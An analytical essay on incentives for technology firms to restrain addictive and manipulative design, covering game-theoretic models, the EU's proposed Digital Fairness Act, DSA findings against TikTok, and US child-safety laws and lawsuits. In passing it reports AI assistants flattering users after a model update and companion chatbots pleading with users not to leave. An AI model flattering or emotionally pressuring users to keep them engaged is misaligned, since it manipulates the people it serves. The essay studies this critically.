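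In Game A, each company earns 100 without restraint and would earn only 93 if both were restrained, so a law that restrained both would cost each of them 7. In Game B, each earns 95 without restraint and would earn 100 if both were restrained. Game B is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than they could have been. The companies in Game B would therefore welcome a rule that restrained them both.

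They might even manage without the rule if they face the same choice every year. Suppose each company stays restrained as long as the other does, and abandons restraint for good after any breach. A company that breaks ranks gains 8 in the first year, by earning 108 instead of 100. It loses 5 in every later year, by earning 95 instead of 100. If it values a year's profit at a fraction δ of the profit from the year before, restraint is worth keeping when

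5δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 8

which means that δ must be at least 8/13, or about 0.62. An established company that values next year's profit at 0.9 of this year's passes easily. It would keep its word even if the rival took four years to notice a breach, because 0.9⁴ is about 0.66. A start-up that gives itself an even chance of surviving the year values next year's profit at 0.5 at most, so it would break ranks immediately.

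The arrangement also fails if nobody can detect a breach. A rival can see that autoplay has returned, and users complained about the flattery in OpenAI's HH update as soon as they received it. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell that a company had weakened a penalty on preference shift inside its ranking model. Patience doesn't guarantee restraint either. In Game B, a company that expects its rival to be unrestrained earns 95 by doing the same and only 85 by holding back, so both companies can remain unrestrained.

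In Game A, no amount of patience makes restraint worthwhile. An unrestrained company earns at least 100 whatever its rival does, compared with 93 if both show restraint, so the rival can't make it worse off than under shared restraint. Only something outside the game, such as a fine or the threat of a lawsuit, could change the company's choice.

Real constraints can resemble either game, depending on where the lost use goes. The estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use suggests that companies funded by advertising face something closer to Game A. If every app helped people stick to their plans, much of that time would go to sleep, work or friends, and the whole industry would show fewer ads. The more users want this kind of restraint, the more these companies would lose if they all provided it.

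Game B better describes contests in which companies spend money to take users from one another. Ichihashi and Kim prove a version of this. If making a platform more addictive is expensive enough, competing platforms become more addictive than is good for their own profits, and all of them would earn more under a shared cap. Flattery by assistants could also fit Game B. Most people who want help with homework or a spreadsheet will ask some assistant for it, so a rule that made all assistants less flattering might lead few of them to stop using assistants altogether. Nobody has measured this. A companion app whose users come mainly for affection would probably fit Game A.

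Some restraint benefits a company even when it acts alone, so it requires neither a common rule nor a patient rival. When Facebook sent its users fewer notifications, they eventually visited more often.

### Reasons to expect more restraint than the argument predicts

A company with market power can tolerate losing some engagement. The trap that keeps students on TikTok would still keep them there if TikTok became calmer, because their friends would still be there. But Allcott and colleagues note that newer platforms depend less on connections between people who know each other and more on strangers' videos selected by an algorithm, and that AI-generated content may weaken network effects further. Assistants have even less of this protection, because a user can switch to another one without persuading friends to switch too.

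Market power also protects a company only from its rivals. A monopolist that sells advertising still loses money when people use its product less, so it has a reason to avoid restraint even without competition. Facebook's network gave it an obvious advantage in 2020, but the company still preferred a weaker demotion of objectionable posts after a stronger one reduced sessions.

In Ichihashi and Kim's model, subscriptions deal with that problem more directly, because platforms that charge a fixed price have no reason to be addictive. But when people have a fixed amount of time to spend, the model shows they can be better off with free, somewhat addictive platforms than with harmless ones that charge. Subscribers may also pay for the very thing a constraint removes, as when paying customers persuaded OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o.

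Concern for reputation restrains companies most when users can see the influence, as with HH's flattery or a companion app's pleas to stay. If companies give up only the methods users resent, they will keep using the subtler ones.

Employees can object to influence that users never notice, but their record is mixed. OpenAI released HH even though some of its staff had doubts. One reader of Vendrov and Nixon's essay guessed that many people join large technology companies to improve users' lives, then drift away from that goal or come to believe that the company's metrics already serve it. Staff objections probably matter more when employees can show that a change harms users than when they only feel that it is wrong.

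One objection is that companies lack good measurements more than good incentives. Vendrov and Nixon ask why recommenders that serve users' considered interests do not already exist if they would be valuable. They answer that the research is too difficult and risky for any one company to fund, and that its results would benefit everyone. They compare the situation to image recognition, where Google did not fund the 2012 breakthrough but invested heavily once somebody else had shown that the method worked. On this view, companies will quickly adopt better recommenders once there is strong enough evidence that they are practical and profitable.

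The Netflix employee's comments support part of this. The employee did not know how to measure whether a recommender was aligned with its users' interests, and said that without a measurement nobody could tell whether they were making progress. OpenAI had a similar problem when it launched HH without a test for sycophancy.

But better measurement helps only if a company acts on what it finds. Vendrov and Nixon expect companies to invest once the new systems are profitable, but that would not help with a constraint that protects users and loses money. Facebook could make its feed milder only because it had measured which posts users considered bad for the world, but it would not act on that measurement as strongly once doing so reduced user sessions.

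## What regulation can and cannot hold in place

Facebook might have kept its stronger demotion of objectionable posts if its rivals had been required to do the same, or if the milder version had exposed it to a large fine. A law can bind rivals equally, so that users have less reason to leave a restrained product, and it can fine companies for harmful influence, so that an unrestrained product no longer earns more.

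A rule that applies to every company protects each one only from losing use to its rivals. Such losses could be most of what Facebook would lose by hiding toxic posts, since its users seemed to move to unfiltered sites. But if people respond to calmer feeds by going to bed earlier, every company loses use, as in the earlier Game A. Companies will then obey the rule only if they would lose more by disobeying than by obeying.

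### The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a Digital Fairness Act. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it. The act would replace a 2005 directive, which each of the 27 member states had to write into its own law, with a single regulation. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Digital Fairness Act* that it would cover any trader that targets EU consumers, so a company could not escape it by moving its headquarters abroad.

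Article 10 of the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would forbid companies to design or run an interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). An annex lists practices that are always unfair, such as false claims that stock is running out, and the Commission could add others without a new law. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services, already contains a similar ban, but that ban applies only to online platforms and exempts practices that older consumer and data-protection laws cover. Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface, including the makers of assistants and companion apps.

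Article 17 would require companies to let adults switch off features that are designed to encourage compulsive use, or that a company could reasonably foresee would encourage it. These include autoplay, endless scrolling and streaks, which count how many days in a row someone has used an app. According to a Chinese news report, *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), they also include notifications unrelated to the user's own activity. Users could also switch off functions in which an AI system simulates a personal relationship to keep them talking.

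Consumer law has mostly dealt with purchases, but people can lose hours to a feed without buying anything. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that the proposed Act counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", which the law protects from distortion. An AI companion that pleads with its user not to leave could therefore break the law even if it sells nothing during the conversation.

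The off switch for simulated relationships would work well in an affectionate homework assistant, which would still be useful without the affection. It would do less in a companion app, where the relationship is the product and the most attached users are the least likely to turn it off. It is also unclear whether the switch would cover flattery. After OpenAI's HH update, the assistant praised people's business plans, which it could do without pretending to be a friend.

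The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaches widespread across the EU. Benton (2026) notes in *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices* that this power comes with a separate reform of enforcement, which also has to pass. National authorities would have a lower maximum fine in cross-border cases, but each country would have to set that maximum at 4% or more of turnover in the countries concerned. Companies would have twelve months to comply after the Act entered into force.

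### What the Commission expects the Act to achieve

The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the Act would save consumers €88.4 billion between 2025 and 2035, or €8 to 9 billion a year. With the value of lost time included, the benefit would be €13.7 billion a year, about twenty times the €678 million a year that businesses would spend on compliance. Even if the benefit were a tenth of that estimate, it would still be about twice the cost.

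The estimated financial savings look optimistic. Kitson (2026), in *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*, reports official data that put consumers' current losses from problematic digital practices at €10.3 billion a year. If the two estimates cover the same losses, the Act would have to prevent about four-fifths of them. It may come closer to that share for subscription traps, where it sets firm rules, than for features that users have to switch off themselves.

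The difference between the two benefit figures suggests that the assessment values the time saved at roughly €5 billion a year, or about €11 for each of the EU's 450 million people. Allcott and colleagues estimated that their American participants lost 48 minutes a day to self-control problems, or about 290 hours a year. If Europeans lose even roughly as much, the €5 billion figure implies either that the Act would recover a tiny part of that time or that each hour is worth a few cents.

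The €678 million is what businesses would spend to comply with the whole Act, including its rules on influencers, games and subscriptions. Advertising revenue that a feed loses because people watch less is a separate cost, and for a company such as TikTok it could be much larger.

### The case against TikTok

The Commission already has some power over addictive design. Under the DSA, the largest platforms must assess the systemic risks their services create and take effective steps to reduce them. The relevant article does not mention addictive design, but DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (2026) points to an explanatory recital on interfaces that "may stimulate behavioural addictions".

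On 6 February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken these rules. The features at issue were infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations (Verfassungsblog, 2026). In the Commission's view, TikTok had not adequately assessed or reduced their risks. *Beyond transparency* describes the finding as the first time the EU had treated addictive design as a violation in its own right.

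The Commission does not appear to have reached a final decision on that finding. It issued a second preliminary finding in July, on the protection of minors, and a third on 6 November, on the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's main feed. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. This can damage people's mental health when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

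The November finding concerns the recommender itself, so it comes closer to addressing preference shift than a rule about autoplay does. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that investigators chose to study videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, including the "what I eat in a day" trend. Such a video may become harmful only after a user has seen a few hundred like it. The investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos, and an official said they had not needed the exact algorithm.

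The Commission concluded that TikTok's safeguards do not work. It found that dispersion, TikTok's method for breaking up runs of similar videos, was ineffective. Refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want instead of signals such as how long they watch.

TikTok's risk report was of little use to the regulator. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that TikTok rated the broader category of risks from engagement as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. It supported the lower rating partly with counts of the rule-breaking videos it had removed. But dispersion applies to videos that break no rule, so these counts cannot show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same sad theme.

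The DSA also gives users of the largest platforms a right to a feed that does not use profiling. The right has applied since 2023, but there seems to be no public figure for how many people use it. The design of the choice probably matters a great deal. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to remember users' choice, after the campaign group Bits of Freedom complained that Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the profiled feed. The company would bear most of the loss from removing personal data only if many people chose the feed without profiling and stayed with it.

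### Stricter rules for children and chatbots

The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, is stricter than the Digital Fairness Act because it would ban addictive features for children instead of letting them opt out. According to Martin, it would also stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. The word "solely" could make this rule very weak, because a platform could add a survey answer to its ranking score with a tiny weight and still rank almost entirely by clicks and watch time.

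Some American states already restrict personalized feeds for children. California's SB 976, passed in 2024, bars platforms from using children's personal information to choose what appears in their feeds unless a parent consents. A federal appeals court upheld most of the law against an industry challenge in September 2025. Until 2027, it protects only users the platform actually knows are minors, which gives platforms some reason to avoid learning users' ages.

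Laws on companion chatbots mostly require companies to inform and protect users, and put few limits on attempts to keep them talking. Since November 2025, New York has required companion apps to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar rules and also requires regular break reminders for users the company knows are minors. It lets people harmed by violations sue for at least $1,000 per violation. An earlier draft would have banned unpredictable rewards meant to encourage more use, but legislators removed that clause. A companion that responds to a user's goodbye by hinting that it has one more thing to say could still comply with both states' rules on reminders.

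Other governments have tried to keep children off the products. Since December 2025, Australia has required platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. France passed a law for under-15s in July 2026, but its Constitutional Council objected to the law's effects on free expression and privacy. An age limit takes away a platform's young audience but doesn't change the feed for everyone else.

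### The Los Angeles verdict

Courts can award damages for harmful influence without a new law. In March 2026 a Los Angeles court held Meta and Google liable for psychological harm to K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman who said their apps had been addictive since her childhood, and awarded her $6 million. The court heard that as a teenager she had spent up to 16 hours a day on social media. Her lawyers challenged the products' design rather than any particular post, and showed an internal Meta document from 2015 about using teenagers' psychological weaknesses to retain them.

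That sum is trivial for either company. If restraint cost 7% of revenue, a company with annual revenue of $200 billion, about as much as Meta had in 2025, would lose $14 billion a year. It would have to pay more than 2,300 awards of $6 million every year to lose as much.

But other claims are far larger. 张 reports that California, Colorado and two other states accuse Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to addict minors and are seeking $1.4 trillion. Courts rarely award close to what plaintiffs demand in such cases, but a 1% chance of paying the full sum would be an expected loss of $14 billion. Clay Calvert, a media-law specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, says a series of similar rulings would force the companies to rethink their designs.

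Settlements may change recommenders less than regulators' investigations do. TikTok recently settled a case with Alabama, and European officials told Martin that the settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommender as their own investigation.

### When a 6% fine deters

Suppose restraint would cost a company 7% of its revenue each year, and a company that refuses has a 50% chance of being fined 6% of a year's revenue. The expected fine is 3% of revenue, so a company that cares only about profit will refuse. It would refuse even if the fine were certain, because the fine would still be less than the cost of restraint.

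The comparison gets worse the longer enforcement takes. If *c* is the yearly cost of restraint, *T* the number of years before the fine, *F* the fine and *p* the probability of having to pay it, the fine deters only if

p × F > c × T

A company that resists for three years keeps 21% of a year's revenue and still expects to pay 3%.

But the EU's fine is a stronger deterrent than this suggests, because it is a share of worldwide revenue, while the company only has to restrain its product in Europe. If Europe provides a quarter of the company's revenue, restraint there costs 1.75% of worldwide revenue a year.

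| Where the company would restrain itself | Time before the fine | Revenue kept by refusing | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | 1 year | 7% | 3% |
| Europe only | 1 year | 1.75% | 3% |
| Europe only | 2 years | 3.5% | 3% |
| Europe only | 33 months | 4.8% | 3% |

The fine now deters if it arrives within about 20 months. The last row uses a delay of about 33 months, the time from February 2024, when the Commission opened its case against TikTok, to November 2026, when it issued its third preliminary finding. With that delay, the company would need to expect an 80% chance of the maximum fine for restraint to be more profitable.

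Fines from national authorities may not deter at all. If a country caps fines at 4% of a company's revenue in the countries concerned, the company would make a single payment of at most 4% to keep 7% of that revenue every year.

The simplest addition would be a fine that grows with the length of the breach. If a company had an even chance of escaping the fine, it would have to be at least 14% of revenue for each year in which restraint would have cost 7%. A regulator could also order a company to change its product and charge it for every day it delays. The DSA allows daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily worldwide turnover. Over a full year, the maximum would come to 5% of annual revenue, nearly three times what the company in the example keeps by refusing in Europe. But these penalties start only after the Commission has issued an order, so a company can still profit from a slow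 investigation.

Better detection would also help, since doubling the chance of a fine raises the expected fine as much as doubling its size. Damages could add to the cost of delay, because a company that delays for three years may injure more users than one that delays for a month.

### Off switches and defaults

The same fine would be a much stronger deterrent if complying cost companies little. Suppose 5% of users turn off a product's addictive features and then use it 16% less. That was the average reduction among everyone offered time limits in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, including people who set none. Total use would fall by 0.8%. If revenue fell in proportion and Europe provided a quarter of it, letting users turn these features off would cost the company 0.2% of its worldwide revenue a year. An expected fine of 3% of worldwide annual revenue would deter the company from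 refusing to offer this option, even if enforcement took more than a decade.

Now suppose that the features are off unless users turn them on, and that 80% leave them off. Total use falls by 12.8%, and the rule costs 3.2% of worldwide revenue a year, so the company may make more money by breaking the law for a year and risking the fine. The shares are invented, and autoplay may affect use less than a time limit does. But whether the features start on or off could easily matter more to companies and users than whether a switch exists.

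The Commission considered turning attention-maximising features off by default for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) reports in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the Commission rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal is a policy adviser at European Digital Rights (EDRi), a campaign group that had asked in *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) for features that encourage people to spend time or money to be off by default.

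She argues that the proposal leaves people to protect themselves against practices that companies design, test and profit from. She also cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. These respondents had chosen to answer a consultation and supported regulation, so the figure probably overstates demand among ordinary users. But few people use existing time limits, which supports her main point.

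A badly designed switch could also turn people against the law. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the Act for the Greens in the European Parliament, expects the switch to become another "cookie banner", a notice people dismiss without reading. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* that she said large technology companies had wanted exactly this opt-out approach.

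The proposal offers some protection against companies that hide the switch. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the switch must be very visible, and Article 29 would ban any design that undermines compliance with the new digital rules. A company could still obey the rules by showing a clear switch that most people never touch. Domínguez de Olazábal also warns that a company accused of manipulation might use the switch as a defence.

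### Is "addictive design" a sound category?

Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank, calls addictive design a made-up category. It argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that no clinical evidence shows that the features labelled addictive cause addiction. It adds that if a feature is addictive because it leads to "excessive" use, books and television might be addictive too.

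The clinical objection has limited force, because a consumer law does not need a diagnosis. In experiments, most people who were offered a time limit set one without being paid to, and they used their apps less as a result. This is good evidence that they had been spending more time than they wanted, whether or not they were ill. But the experiments tested limits on whole apps, so they are weak evidence that autoplay or endless scrolling in particular was responsible.

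The objection that the category is vague is stronger. Neither "compulsive" nor "excessive" is defined by a number of hours. A company could not be sure in advance whether a drama series with a cliffhanger in every episode breaks the rule, and two regulators could disagree. A list of named features is clearer, but companies can work around it. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that addictive and manipulative designs follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement. If so, a company that has to remove autoplay has a strong incentive to find a substitute. The Commission could later add the substitute to the list, but the list would always lag behind the designs companies use.

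### Influence that people want

Some people like the features the Act would restrict. When asked why adults should not get the same ban as children, Virkkunen cited streaks for exercising or learning a language. Such a streak resembles the trainer's nudge to Diana in the earlier example.

An off switch works well for streaks because people who value them can keep them, but a ban for children removes that choice. If the KIDS Act covers language apps as well as feeds, a 14-year-old would lose a reminder that might have kept them learning Spanish. The drafters could exempt educational services, but companies that make games and feeds would then have a reason to call their products educational.

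The ban on manipulative interfaces is less of a threat to good influence, since a tutor can encourage a frightened pupil without deceiving or manipulating them. But its wording leaves some borderline cases unclear, such as a therapy chatbot that urges a reluctant user to go outside. To avoid the risk of a large fine, a cautious company might remove the urging even though no regulator had objected to it, making the product less useful to its users.

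### Preference shift remains out of reach

None of these laws directly limits preference shift. A company could remove autoplay, offer every switch the laws require and still train its recommender to encourage whichever tastes produce the most engagement over the next year. Regulators cannot simply forbid this, because nobody can yet reliably measure how much a system has changed what real users want.

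The TikTok case suggests a partial workaround. Regulators can count how many similar videos an account receives after watching the first one, without knowing what happens in anyone's mind. A feed would shape tastes through repeated exposure, so limiting repetition should limit some of the shaping. But the same count would also flag the funk listener's two months of jazz. Regulators would still have to decide which subjects are harmful, which is easier for videos about self-harm than for outrage or celebrity gossip.

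Testing whether a safeguard changes users requires comparing people who have it with people who do not. Companies already run such comparisons. According to an internal review that Bloomberg reported, TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. A regulator that requires proof that a safeguard works may therefore cause companies to withhold it from some users. The regulator could reduce the danger by keeping minors out of these trials and ending the trials as soon as the results are clear.

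### Audits and industry standards

The DSA already requires the largest platforms to undergo an independent audit every year. Auditors can easily check that a switch exists, but compliance is harder to check when the company sets its own target. TikTok's risk report does not specify how much repetition the company tolerates. In the report, as quoted by Isola, TikTok writes only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information".

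A standard could set a numerical limit, such as the largest share of a new account's first 200 videos that may concern one sensitive subject. Every platform would then face the same test, and an auditor could run it without seeing the ranking model. Companies might write such a standard themselves. They would know better than legislators what is practical, but they would also have a reason to choose a limit they already meet.

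A published test is also easier to game. A platform could learn to recognise test accounts and show them a more varied feed, which is why the Commission keeps its methods secret. A public limit with secret checks would avoid part of this problem, since companies would know the limit but not which accounts a regulator was watching.

Companies could follow an industry standard without a legal penalty where they gain from restraining themselves together, as in the earlier Game B, because an agreed test would help each company notice when another had broken the standard. The standard would do little to enforce a constraint that reduces the whole industry's revenue. In that case, the standard and the audit can establish that a company has broken the rule, but the company will comply only if the penalty is larger than what it earns by breaking it.
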